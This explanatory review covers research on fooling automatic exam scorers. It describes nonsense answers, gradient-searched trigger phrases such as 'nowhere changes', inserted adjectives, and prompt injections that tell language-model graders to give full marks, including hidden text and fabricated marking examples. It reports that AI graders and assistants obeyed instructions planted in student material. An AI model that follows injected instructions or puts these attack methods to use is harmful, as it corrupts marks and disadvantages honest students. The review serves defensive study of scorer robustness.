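Some of that credit may have been fair. Nobody marked the shuffled answers by hand, and a lenient teacher might find an idea or two in a jumble of the right words. The same is true of answers made from five-word runs, which can preserve a whole phrase from a good answer. Answers made of random characters deserve no credit, but each scorer accepted more than 90% of them on its worst question. That was question 2, about an experiment on stretching plastics, for the n-gram scorer and question 10, in physics, for the neural network.

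### How a random string earns marks

The paper's title quotes one of the accepted strings, "nswvtnvakgxpm", which the n-gram scorer scored as a fully correct answer to the plastics question. It contains the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg", the three most prominent features in the random answers that got the highest score.

Training gave the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" positive weights because they went along with high marks on the plastics question. Good answers often include words such as "constant" and "investigation", or "kg" for kilogram. In real answers, the pairs nearly always appear within sensible text, so training never penalized them for appearing alone. As a result, the fragments that help a scorer tolerate misspellings can also earn credit on their own.

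The three pairs can't fully explain the acceptance rate of over 90%, because even a string of 200 random letters and spaces has only about a 56% chance of containing at least one of them. Other pairs must have contributed, or the scorer tended to give marks to answers it couldn't interpret.

The second possibility is plausible because few students got this question completely wrong. Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, found that human markers gave a zero to only 13% of the ASAP answers to the plastics question. A scorer trained on these answers therefore has few worthless examples to learn from, and those are English sentences about plastics.

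Small details of the scorer and the test strings also seem to matter a great deal. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues trained a similar n-gram scorer on answers to the same question, but it rejected more than 99% of strings of random letters. Their strings used each letter about as often as real text does, whereas Ding and colleagues made every letter equally likely, which produces many more rare pairs such as "kg". The two scorers also used different software. The result for "nswvtnvakgxpm" shows what can go wrong with character features, but similar scorers may not fail this way.

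### What the countermeasures cost

Ding and colleagues tried to make the n-gram scorer harder to fool by changing its features. Adding grammatical relations from a parser, such as "koala" joined to "panda" by "and", raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points. Adding sequences of parts of speech didn't help, and the scorer became worse at rejecting text made from general English.

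Removing features worked much better. Without character runs and single words, the scorer relied only on answer length and runs of two to five words. It accepted fewer than 40% of the worthless answers made from runs of words and rejected all the others. The neural network improved less when the researchers removed its character component. It rejected about 15% more of the answers made from character runs or random words, but remained very vulnerable to most types of worthless answer.

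The harm falls on students who spell badly, because the scorer loses its robustness to misspellings. Ding and colleagues warn that a scorer could easily discriminate against these students while rejecting nearly all nonsense.

Another countermeasure was to add 1,000 worthless answers, marked zero, to the training data. Shuffled answers worked best. They contain the vocabulary of right answers, so the scorer has to learn that vocabulary alone isn't enough, and training on them also helped it reject other types of nonsense. Of the changes to the n-gram scorer that Ding and colleagues compared, training on shuffled answers reduced agreement with human marks the least, though the scorer still accepted some worthless answers.

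The researchers also tried filtering the scorer's input without changing the scorer. They added the correctly spelled words from the ASAP answers to a spell checker's dictionary, then counted the words in each answer that weren't in it. If an answer had too many, the filter flagged it for a teacher to inspect. The filter caught much of the nonsense, but it also flagged about 3.6% of real student answers.

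The paper gives the threshold as a non-word rate of 86%. This is hard to believe, because earlier work on ASAP found mistakes in only about 3% of words, and hardly any real answers can consist almost entirely of non-words. The intended threshold may have been at least 86% real words.

The filter would flag about 36 of 1,000 honest students, mostly those with the worst spelling. That may be acceptable if a teacher reads their answers, but not if they automatically get a zero. The filter also can't detect keyword lists or shuffled answers, because the words in them are real.

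A second filter flagged any answer containing a word with zero probability, meaning one that never appeared in the training answers. It caught more of the worthless answers than the spelling filter did, but it also flagged more than half of the real ones, because new students keep using words that earlier students didn't.

### Different languages, different questions

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues extended these tests to German, French and Spanish, using a total of 468,000 worthless answers to three ASAP questions. For each question, they trained six n-gram scorers, each on a different set of marked answers. The largest set came from the American students in ASAP, and another was a random sample of 300 of those answers per question. The other four came from paid online workers who answered the same questions in English, German, French or Spanish, with 187 to 393 answers per question.

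The table gives adversarial rejection rates, as percentages, for two of the methods. One copied random words from the question, and the other took words from general text in the same language.

| Training answers | Question's words: Q1 | Q2 | Q10 | General text: Q1 | Q2 | Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, students | 99 | 76 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| English, 300 students | 95 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
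| English, online workers | 100 | 96 | 46 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| German | 100 | 33 | 48 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| French | 99 | 40 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Spanish | 61 | 25 | 28 | 96 | 98 | 19 |

Copying words from the question rarely worked on question 1, except in Spanish, where nearly all accepted answers got full marks. On question 10, it earned some credit more than half the time in every language. Copying five words in a row generally worked about as well as copying single words.

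The language differences are hard to interpret. Spanish scorers were often among the weakest, but each language also had different writers and a different mixture of marks. The three English sets show how much writers and marks can matter. On question 10, the English scorer trained on online workers' answers rejected 71% of the general text, while the one trained on students' answers rejected 18% of the same text, although its training set was more than six times as large.

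On questions 2 and 10, the scorers trained on 300 student answers gave marks to all the general English text and nearly all the German, French and Spanish text, none of which was in their training data. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suspect that too few of the training answers had scored zero (14% and 17%) for the scorers to learn to recognize a wrong answer.

The results for question 10 support this. The scorers rejected at most 19% of the general text in the three sets where 17% to 19% of the answers scored zero, but at least 71% in the three sets where 33% to 40% did. Question 2 is an exception, because only 13% of the full set of student answers scored zero and the scorer still rejected nearly all the general text. A shortage of zeros therefore probably makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

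Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. On real answers to question 10, the scorer trained on 300 student answers had a QWK of 0.56, about the same as the scorers for online workers' answers in English (0.56) and German (0.55). But it rejected none of the general text, while those two rejected 71% and 88%.

Apart from the two failed scorers, every scorer rejected at least 98.9% of the lists of nouns from the question. Word lists did earn marks in the Edgenuity reports, but Edgenuity gave credit for the presence of a keyword, while these scorers also used length and runs of words. The lists were only six or seven words long, much shorter than the other worthless answers, so longer lists might have earned marks more often.

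Laarmann-Quante and colleagues also inserted random adjectives into real answers that human graders had given a zero. The scorer trained on the full set of student answers rejected 94% of these on question 1, but only 45% on question 2 and 34% on question 10. The paper gives no rejection rate for the same answers without the adjectives, so it isn't clear how much the adjectives contributed.

All of these scorers were fairly weak, with QWKs from 0.15 to 0.73 on real answers. The exact rates would differ for a better scorer, but the variation between questions is a good reason not to judge resistance to gaming from one question or one kind of nonsense.

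### Copied words on a medical exam

More recent scorers compare whole answers instead of adding up fragments. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests ACTA, a scorer for medical exams. ACTA uses embeddings to find the most similar answer that people have already marked, and gives the new answer the same mark if the two are similar enough. On real answers, ACTA is nearly as accurate as a human marker.

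The 71 questions came from an exam taken by medical students in the United States and Canada. A typical question describes a patient, such as a man with tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs, and asks for the most likely diagnosis, which in this case is Guillain-Barré syndrome. The researchers simulated three things a student might try: copying random words from the description, submitting a ChatGPT summary of the case, and combining the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Under the exam's rules, all three should be marked wrong.

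They also asked GPT-4 to mark the answer, giving it the question but no reference answer. The table shows how often each grader marked the gamed answers as right.

| Gamed answer | ACTA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3% |
| Right and wrong answers together | 43.5% | 1% |

These questions have no partial credit, so an accepted answer got the full mark. This makes "accepted" a stricter term here than in the ASAP experiments.

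Listing several answers was by far the best strategy against ACTA. It requires some knowledge, since one of the answers must be right, but a student who has narrowed the diagnosis down to two possibilities can list both instead of choosing. Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues had earlier studied a similar scorer and found that 57% of such lists succeeded, according to a summary by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues. The lists probably succeed because adding another disease to the right diagnosis doesn't move the answer's embedding far from those of the right answers.

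GPT-4 almost always noticed the extra diagnosis. It was also much better than ACTA on summaries, but possibly worse on copied words. The difference on copied words, between 6.1% and 11%, could be due to chance, because GPT-4 marked only 100 answers of each type. ACTA marked more than 14,000 answers made of copied words.

GPT-4's explanations suggest how copied words could earn marks. When an answer was too general to point to any disease, the model sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then accepted the answer as if the student had made that diagnosis. It made a similar mistake with a summary saying that a man on malaria drugs showed signs of hemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells. The right answer was hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder. GPT-4 gave the summary credit even though it repeated the symptom without naming the cause.

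These explanations may not describe what produced the marks, since a language model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its decision. The failure they describe still differs from that of the n-gram scorers. An n-gram scorer adds up fragments, so it can accept nonsense because of "kg", but it has no medical knowledge with which to fill in a missing diagnosis.

### Hedging and padding with language-model graders

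Repeating an answer didn't help in Walsh and Ivan's test of personal skills, but few other studies have tried these strategies on newer language-model graders.

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) used factual questions, but language models wrote the answers. GPT-4.1 mini and a small Qwen model answered about 3,600 difficult questions from two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They then answered again in three other ways: at greater length, with several possible answers when unsure, or with the right answer near the start and a contradictory one later. For the last method, the researchers gave the two models the answer choices. Four language models compared each answer with the reference answer.

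The tricks mostly lowered average scores. When the graders had to mark GPQA answers as either right or wrong, the multiple-answer strategy got a wrong answer accepted in at most 9.4% of cases.

The new answers were often worse, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that the graders detected the trick. One question asked how the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion compare with those from hydrogen. The plain answer said they are one-ninth as long, while the vague version said only that they are shorter, often by a factor "related to the square of the atomic number", and so deserved less credit. Some of the apparent successes may also have been fair, because a model answering a second time may have got the question right.

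When the graders could give partial credit, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the success rate rose to between 13% and 49%. Khatore and colleagues conclude that right-or-wrong marking is more robust. That may be true, but their definition of success favours right-or-wrong marking, because it required a rise from 0 to 1, whereas any increase under partial credit counted as a success, even from 0.3 to 0.4. Average scores under partial credit fell in about half of the comparisons and rose slightly in the rest, so many of the successes were probably small gains offset by losses on other questions.

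The choice of grader affected scores more than the tricks did. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the four graders, gave much higher scores on GPQA than the others and accepted every answer on some sets of questions.

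## Can a few added words make a wrong answer pass?

A student can copy the question or list several diagnoses without special tools, but a program with access to a trained scorer can search for weaknesses much more thoroughly. It adds words to wrong answers and keeps the additions that get the most answers accepted. The main studies, from 2020 to 2022, tested these attacks on scorers built on BERT and T5, both transformers of that period. Their figures do not cover the language-model graders of 2026.

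### Searching for a universal trigger

A universal trigger is a short string of words that raises scores when added to almost any answer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to search for triggers in other tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, 2020) adapted the method to short-answer grading.

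One study trained a BERT scorer on SciEntsBank, following a published design whose developers said it outperformed human graders, and then attacked it. The scorer compares each answer with a reference answer and labels it "correct", "incorrect" or "contradictory". One question asks how a student can tell which of two minerals is harder. The scorer rejected the answer "that it stay the scratch" but accepted it when the words "none exits" were added to the front.

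The search begins with a neutral string such as "the the the", which the program puts in front of a batch of wrong answers. It then replaces words in the string to reduce the loss for the label "correct". For a single answer, the loss is

$$L = -\ln P(\text{correct})$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is the probability the scorer gives to that label. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51.

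Testing every word in the vocabulary in every position would take too long, so the program estimates which words are worth testing. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}} L$, shows how the loss would change if each number in a word's embedding $\mathbf{e}$ rose slightly. Replacing that word with one whose embedding is $\mathbf{e}'$ should change the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx (\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})^\top \nabla_{\mathbf{e}} L$$

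As an invented example, suppose embeddings have only two entries, the embedding of "the" is (0.1, 0.3), and the gradient is (−2, 1). If "none" is (0.6, 0.2), the estimated change from replacing "the" with "none" is 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.1) × 1 = −1.1. If "plant" is (0.2, 0.7), the estimated change is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the program would try "none" and ignore "plant". If the estimate were exact, "none" would raise a probability from 0.2 to 0.6.

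The real search averages the gradient over the whole batch and picks the most promising words for each position. It runs the scorer on combinations of them, keeps the few best, and repeats with another batch.

Filighera and colleagues also changed how the program chooses the best combinations. With the original criterion, more wrong answers switched from "incorrect" to "contradictory", which doesn't help a student. A criterion aimed at the label "correct" did slightly better, and its best trigger got 50 wrong answers accepted in the unseen-answers test, compared with 43 for the original.

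### How many more wrong answers passed

The researchers trained ten copies of the scorer. They searched for triggers on one copy, Model 8, using 1,227 wrong answers from Beetle, and tried the 20 best triggers on the SciEntsBank test sets. They then tested triggers found on Model 8 on another copy, Model 4. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers accepted without a trigger and with the most successful trigger for each test.

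| Test set | Model 8: no trigger | Model 8: best trigger | Model 4: no trigger | Model 4: best trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | 12.4 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 32.5 |
| Unseen questions | 27.4 | 37.5 | 27.2 | 50.0 |
| Unseen domains | 22.0 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 46.1 |

The best triggers for Model 8 were "none varies", "none would" and "none elsewhere". For Model 4, they were "nowhere changes" and "anywhere." (including the full stop). Two-word triggers worked best on Model 8, whereas Wallace and colleagues found longer ones more effective.

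These increases matter, but most wrong answers still failed in nearly every test. In the earlier work, adding the word "nobody" made one model label as contradictions more than 99% of the sentence pairs in which one sentence followed from the other. Triggers rarely made a model judge that one sentence followed from another when it didn't. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to answer "follows" when two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't contain the words of every sentence.

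It may be hard to get a wrong answer labelled "correct" for the same reason, since a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap with every reference answer. This would fit Filighera and colleagues' observation that many wrong answers that passed showed some familiarity with the topic. Willms and Padó likewise note that the triggers worked only on answers already somewhat similar to the right one.

It isn't clear why words like "none" and "nowhere" should suggest a correct answer. In the earlier work, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, and adding other words with strong associations also fooled the model. Filighera and colleagues left explaining their own triggers to later research.

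Triggers could also lower a student's mark. In the unseen-questions test, Model 8 labelled about 2% of wrong answers "contradictory" without a trigger, but 31% when "none would" was added in front. The same words might get a right answer marked wrong. The paper reports the triggers' effect only on wrong answers, so the size of that risk is unknown.

### What this would mean in an exam

Suppose a student knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and the scorer accepts a share $p$ of wrong answers. If it also accepts every right answer, the expected score is

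$$k + (1-k)\,p$$

Filighera and colleagues show how serious the problem is with the example of a student who knows 20% of the answers on an exam with a 50% pass mark. If $p$, the chance that a wrong answer is accepted, is 37.5%, the student can expect to score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, which is enough to pass. Model 4 accepted 50% of wrong answers to unseen questions, so a student could pass without knowing any of the answers.

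Part of the problem is that the scorer accepts some wrong answers even without a trigger. The student who knows 20% of the answers could already expect a score of 42% from Model 8 without one. The next table uses the formula to show, for each test, the percentage of answers a student must know to expect a score of 50%.

| Test set | Model 8: no trigger | Model 8: best trigger | Model 4: no trigger | Model 4: best trigger |
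|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | 43 | 36 | 39 | 26 |
| Unseen questions | 31 | 20 | 31 | 0 |
| Unseen domains | 36 | 21 | 30 | 7 |

The first row is the most relevant to an exam whose scorer was trained on marked answers to the same questions. In that row, adding the trigger helps a student as much as 7 percentage points more knowledge would with Model 8, and 13 with Model 4. The largest effects come from questions for which the scorer had only a reference answer.

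A student with an expected score of 50% can still fail. If each answer independently has a 50% chance of being accepted, a student with 20 questions will get at least ten accepted about 59% of the time. The formula also assumes that the student's wrong answers are like those in SciEntsBank, where "incorrect" includes partly correct answers. A student who knew nothing about the subject would probably do worse.

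### Do triggers work on a secret scorer?

A testing company can keep its scorer and training data secret, which prevents an outsider from computing the gradient. An attacker could still train a substitute, find triggers for it, and hope they also work on the real scorer. Filighera and colleagues conclude that secrecy is not an effective defence, because their triggers transferred across datasets and across models.

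The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The search on Beetle answers shows that an attacker can find a trigger without the original student answers, but it used the gradients of Model 8, the scorer under attack. Model 4 was a separate scorer, but it had the same design and training data as Model 8. None of the tests used a substitute scorer trained on different answers, which an attacker would need if both the scorer and its training data were secret.

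Triggers did not transfer reliably even between these two closely related models. "Nowhere changes" worked better on Model 4 than on Model 8, but "none would", one of the best triggers on Model 8, made Model 4 accept fewer wrong answers in all three tests. In unseen domains, false acceptances fell from 29% to 22%. An attacker would need a way to try several triggers on the real scorer to find out which ones helped.

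Triggers can also transfer between models whose designs differ more. Wallace and colleagues tested single-word triggers on three models that judge how two sentences relate. On pairs where one sentence followed from the other, the model that had not been used to find the triggers lost the most accuracy. It represented words differently from the other two but had learned from the same dataset.

### Adding adjectives and adverbs

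A teacher who reads "nowhere changes" at the start of an answer will probably notice that something is wrong. In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Filighera and colleagues (2022) tried a less conspicuous attack that needs only the scorer's verdicts, not its gradients or probabilities.

The researchers searched the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts from many fields, for adjectives that came directly before nouns or pronouns and adverbs that came directly before verbs. They removed very common function words and words such as "not", which could turn a wrong answer into a right one, and kept the 100 most frequent adjectives and adverbs. A program then inserted these words, one at a time, in every suitable place in each wrong answer, which can produce hundreds of versions of a single sentence. It submitted every version and recorded which ones the scorer accepted.

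In the paper's example, a student writes that a root grew "because it needs to help the plant stand up". The attack changes "it needs to" to "it immediately needs to", which adds nothing to the explanation and leaves the answer wrong. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues' multilingual tests used a cruder version of this attack, with randomly chosen adjectives.

The table gives the percentage of SciEntsBank's wrong answers that each scorer labelled "incorrect". In the "after" columns, an answer no longer counts towards this percentage if the scorer accepted any altered version of it as correct.

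| Test set | BERT: before | BERT: after | T5: before | T5: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | 83.5 | 73.1 | 82.7 | 66.3 |
| Unseen questions | 65.5 | 48.9 | 75.5 | 54.6 |
| Unseen domains | 76.0 | 60.7 | 72.4 | 55.4 |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they evidently cover only wrong answers. In the unseen-answers test, for example, 26 newly accepted answers lowered BERT's figure by 10.4 percentage points. That implies a total of 250 answers, which is about the number of wrong answers in that test. The losses in the table range from 10 to 21 points. The 22-point loss sometimes given as the maximum comes from a separate test on detecting paraphrases.

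The researchers compared their method with TextFooler, an established attack that uses a scorer's probabilities to find influential words and replaces them with synonyms. On the same BERT scorer, TextFooler caused losses of 8 to 15 points on short answers, slightly less than the inserted words did. It did better on the other language tasks.

A student in an exam couldn't expect gains this large. The program could try hundreds of versions of an answer, while a student usually submits one. Each of the 26 vulnerable answers had 44 successful versions on average, so many insertions must have failed even on those answers. The paper doesn't report how many more wrong answers would pass if a student always used the same adjective. The triggers are easier to spot, but each result for them comes from a single phrase that a student could memorize.

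### Why harmless words changed the verdict

Some of the added words work because they were more common in correct answers in the training data. "Higher", for example, appeared 75 times in correct SciEntsBank answers and only 14 times in incorrect ones. Correct answers also tended to contain slightly more adjectives and adverbs. Like answer length, these patterns help a scorer grade ordinary answers, but they don't show that an answer is right.

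Other successful adjectives, such as "entire" and "considerable", never appeared in the training data. The researchers suggest that BERT treats some of these like similar words it has seen. "Entire", for example, is close in meaning to "complete", which occurred mostly in correct answers. This doesn't explain every case, since "better" also succeeded but was more common in incorrect answers.

BERT's predictions for the vulnerable answers were also less confident, even before anyone changed the answers. It gave most wrong answers a probability of 0.8 to 1 of being incorrect, but gave most of the vulnerable ones only 0.45 to 0.65. One extra word was enough to change the classification because these answers were already near the borderline.

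### Would a human marker notice?

*Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* also reports a test with seven experienced university graders. Four of them rated 30 wrong answers as students had written them, and the other three rated the same answers with an adjective or adverb added. T5 had marked all the altered answers correct. The graders rated, from 1 to 5, how natural and how correct each answer was, and how strongly they suspected an attempt to cheat an automatic scorer.

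The added words made the answers seem less natural, lowering the average rating from 3.68 to 3.09. They didn't make the answers seem more correct (3.01 before, 2.81 after), so the extra credit T5 gave was undeserved. But the original answers averaged near the middle of the correctness scale, which suggests that many were partly right.

The graders were hardly more suspicious of the altered answers than of the originals, with average ratings of 1.99 and 1.85. They wanted to take action in 14 of 120 ratings of the originals but only 5 of 90 ratings of the altered answers. The study was too small to rule out a slight increase in suspicion, and the graders agreed little about which answers looked suspicious. They were not native English speakers, and one said it was hard to tell unnatural answers from bad English.

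That difficulty could harm honest students, because a marker who knows that some students are cheating, but not how, may accuse those who write badly. Among the unaltered answers, graders were more suspicious of those that were less natural or less correct. The answer they suspected most was a garbled but genuine one about testing a rock with vinegar, and two graders wanted to take action over it.

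### The researchers' advice

*Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* recommends checking an automatic scorer's training data for words that are associated with high marks for no good reason. It also recommends that people mark the answers the scorer is uncertain about and learn to recognize attempts to fool it. In this experiment, sending uncertain cases to a person would have caught many of the altered answers.

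The paper also recommends limiting how often students can get instant marks, so they can't test hundreds of versions of an answer. Students should still get an explanation of their marks, although explaining too much could reveal how to exploit the scoring.

Another option is adversarial training, which means training the scorer on gamed answers. This had already helped against nonsense on ASAP. The researchers warn that it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary answers and may not protect against new tricks. Adversarial training has since worked well on the medical exam scorer ACTA against a simpler trick, giving both a right and a wrong diagnosis. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues used it to reduce the acceptance rate for such answers from 43.5% to 4.1%.

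### Could students do this?

Few students are likely to find triggers themselves, because most don't have a copy of the scorer that marks their exams and couldn't write a gradient search. But as Wallace and colleagues point out, anyone who finds a trigger can share it widely, and other students can then use it by typing two words.

The more students share a trigger phrase, the easier it is for a school to search for it, and "nowhere changes" is hard to explain as a coincidence. A trigger may also stop working when the company retrains the scorer, as the differences between Models 4 and 8 suggest. Adjectives are easier to hide, but finding effective ones without access to the model takes many submissions.

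Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, in *Fooling it* (2020), tested what students could do without direct access to the model. They gave the 24 students in a university course on educational technology a web page for submitting answers and seeing the scorer's labels. The students knew only that the scorer was based on BERT. They had a week to find answers that the scorer misjudged, and could earn bonus points for reporting the most interesting ones.

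The students submitted 619 usable answers, and the scorer accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect ones, or 13.4%. Model 8 accepted a similar share of ordinary wrong answers, 12.4%, so the students' rate alone isn't evidence that they were good at fooling the scorer. They were also looking for right answers that it rejected, and according to Filighera and colleagues, they typically stopped submitting wrong answers once they had found a reliable method.

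The individual answers are better evidence. When asked why a seed's root grows first, one student got credit for "plant water" and even for "Because Chewbacca eats plant water". Six of the 14 students who commented on the scorer noticed that it relied on keywords. On a question asking for a definition of a controlled experiment, the scorer rejected "An experiment with only one person" but accepted the same answer with "None exists" in front. That phrase is almost the same as "none exits", one of the triggers from the gradient search. The paper doesn't explain how the student thought of the phrase, but the example shows that someone who sees only the labels can end up with a working trigger.

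These students had an unusual amount of time and feedback, and knew more about educational software than most. But their situation was fairly similar to that of a student who gets instant marks on homework all term and then takes an exam marked by the same program. The risk is probably greatest in such exams, especially if no one reads the answers.

Newer models may resist simple tricks better. *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks by non-experts on essay scorers. Simple changes to the text deceived a BERT-based scorer. A scorer based on Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, was less susceptible but still gave relatively high marks to some of the altered texts. Researchers have also begun to test language-model graders with computer-optimized text, and *GradingAttack*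 (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven open models. A student can also simply tell such a grader what mark to give.

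## Can a student's answer give instructions to a language-model grader?

A prompt injection is text in a student's answer that a language-model grader treats as an instruction. Older scorers can't follow instructions, so a sentence demanding full marks helps only if they happen to give credit for its words. A language-model grader receives its marking rules in plain language, and a student can write instructions in the same form.

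### One text for the rubric and the answer

A grading program usually starts from a template, a fixed text with gaps in it. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one. It starts with an instruction to act as an expert instructor, followed by the question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the rubric, in that order. The program pastes each student's answer into its gap and sends the result to the model as one continuous text.

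The model splits the whole text, including the rubric and the student's answer, into tokens and processes them all in the same way. A human marker knows that the examiner wrote the rubric and the student wrote the answer, but the model has only labels and position to go by. A student can type a heading just like the one above the answer.

*When AI Is Fooled* (2025) compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can largely prevent this attack by sending the commands and the user's data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. Developers train them to give some instructions priority over others, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a student's answer but doesn't rule it out.

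A language model can notice that a document is odd and still act on text hidden in it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five visible questions and an optional challenge, plus a further problem in text that only software could read. Two current AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to write out the answers. Both recognized that the document was peculiar but solved the hidden problem anyway. They were answering the quiz, not grading it, but a grader that reads a student's file must also separate its task from the material it is given.

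### What a student might write

The simplest injection is an instruction to give full marks. A student can also try to change the standard, by claiming that the rubric or the reference answer is no longer valid, or to change the grader's role, by asking it to play a lenient teacher. A less obvious injection replaces instructions with invented marking examples in which poor answers get full marks, so that the grader will treat the real answer the same way.

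Students can also hide the instructions. In *When AI Is Fooled*, an imagined student does this with white letters on a white page or a line of tiny print, which takes only a word processor. This works if the teacher uploads the student's document to a chatbot. A plain answer box removes formatting, so anyone who read the answer would see the instructions. In program code, students can hide instructions in comments, which the computer ignores. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) tests injections in student code, including some in comments and variable names, and counts one as successful only if it raises the mark above what the rubric justifies.

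### One sentence in an exam essay

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested the simplest kind of instruction on real exam writing. They randomly sampled 100 essays by Estonian ninth-graders from a trial of the national exam. GPT-4.1 marked each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. The researchers then added one sentence to the end of every essay, telling the grader to give the maximum score, and repeated the marking.

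The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. GPT-4.1 normally gave the full set of ninth-grade essays an average of about 17.8, so if the sample was typical, the sentence closed about 70% of the gap to full marks. Random variation between gradings would have lowered some scores, so it can't explain why all of them rose.

Karjus and colleagues call this a small investigation, not a systematic analysis. It covers one model and one sentence, and the grading prompt contained no protection. They suggest telling the model not to follow any instructions inside the essay's delimiters (the marks that show where it begins and ends), but they didn't test whether that helps.

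*When AI Is Fooled* tested six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, with their default settings in mid-2025. The chatbots marked 32 answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University on a scale from 0 to 12. One injected instruction was to give at least a pass, and another was to give a mark in the top quarter of the scale. When the chatbot marked one answer at a time, every attack reached its target. Depending on the chatbot, the instruction to give a pass raised marks by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points, and the instruction to give a top mark raised them by 3.8 to 5.6 points.

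When the chatbot received all the answers together, attempts to get a top mark succeeded only 9% to 63% of the time, and the average gain was 0.4 to 2 points. The paper's own figures show a smaller effect on marks, although it says that marking answers together amplifies the bias. The explanations did get worse, more often failing to match the marks or repeating one another.

A student might not do as well as these researchers. In preliminary trials, they found that some chatbots ignored the instruction, mentioned it to the teacher, or gave the requested mark with a justification that didn't fit, and they adjusted their texts to deal with each of these problems. A student without access to the teacher's chatbot could practise on the same public product, but wouldn't know the teacher's prompt.

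### A student who sees only the marks

Li, Filippov and colleagues tried to set stricter limits on what an attacking student can know. Their attacker sees only final marks and doesn't know which model grades the answers, what the prompt contains, or what the rubric says. Students in an exam can't tailor a text to questions they haven't seen, so the attacker uses the same text for every question.

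The test covered 30 questions with 100 real student answers each. More than 20 of the questions were on artificial intelligence, from college classes, and the rest were on essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five models did the grading: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The graders had to reason before giving a mark. The researchers compared three methods:

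- **Handwritten instructions.** Five short texts challenge the rubric, the reference answer, the question, the task or the grader's role.
- **Machine-refined text.** A second language model writes an injection, sees how it changes the marks on practice answers, and tries to improve it over several rounds.
- **Fabricated examples.** The student's answer follows 32 invented cases of marking, all with full marks. In one of them, the answer is blank and the explanation praises technical details that aren't there.

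An attack counted as successful if the score went up at all, and on average 56.9% of attacks succeeded. The size of the gains is more informative, so the next table shows the average gain from handwritten instructions as a percentage of the marking scale.

| Grader | Artificial intelligence | Essays | Chemistry | Earth science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 43 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 31 | 47 | 76 |
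| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34 | 11 | 22 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 40 | 70 | 83 |

On the earth science questions, marked from 0 to 4, Gemini raised scores by about three points on average. Llama raised the score of every answer in all four subjects. An answer that already had full marks could not have gained points, so the test apparently included none.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the handwritten instructions and the machine-refined text. Neither raised more than 9% of the scores it gave in any subject. In earth science, each lowered the average score by about 6% of the scale, and a student who tried either would have been more likely to lose marks than to gain any.

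The fabricated examples did work on Claude. They raised 53% of its scores on artificial intelligence, 72% on essays, 44% on earth science and 20% on chemistry. The average gain was 15% to 24% of the scale, except in chemistry, where it was 3% and not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the examples contain no order for a model to refuse. They also resemble the genuine marked examples in many grading prompts.

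Fabricated examples would be awkward to use on a short-answer question. If all 32 are about as long as the one printed in the paper, they add roughly 2,500 words to an answer that may need only two sentences. A length limit on the answer box would stop this version of the attack. The paper didn't test the attack with only two or three examples.

Machine-refined text was weaker and less consistent than the other two methods. The researchers attribute this to the attacking model's feedback, which was a score and didn't show why an attempt failed. The method also needs more access than an exam allows. The attacking model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with weakened safety training, could practise on Gemini 3 Flash with 20 answers to other questions. A real student would need a practice grader, such as one that gives instant marks on homework.

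### How many of the successes are noise?

Because a language-model grader's scores can vary from run to run, some of these "successes" would occur even if the student added nothing. Suppose the injection really raises a share $e$ of the scores, and noise raises a share $u$ of the others. The success rate is then

$$s = e + (1-e)\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{s-u}{1-u}.$$

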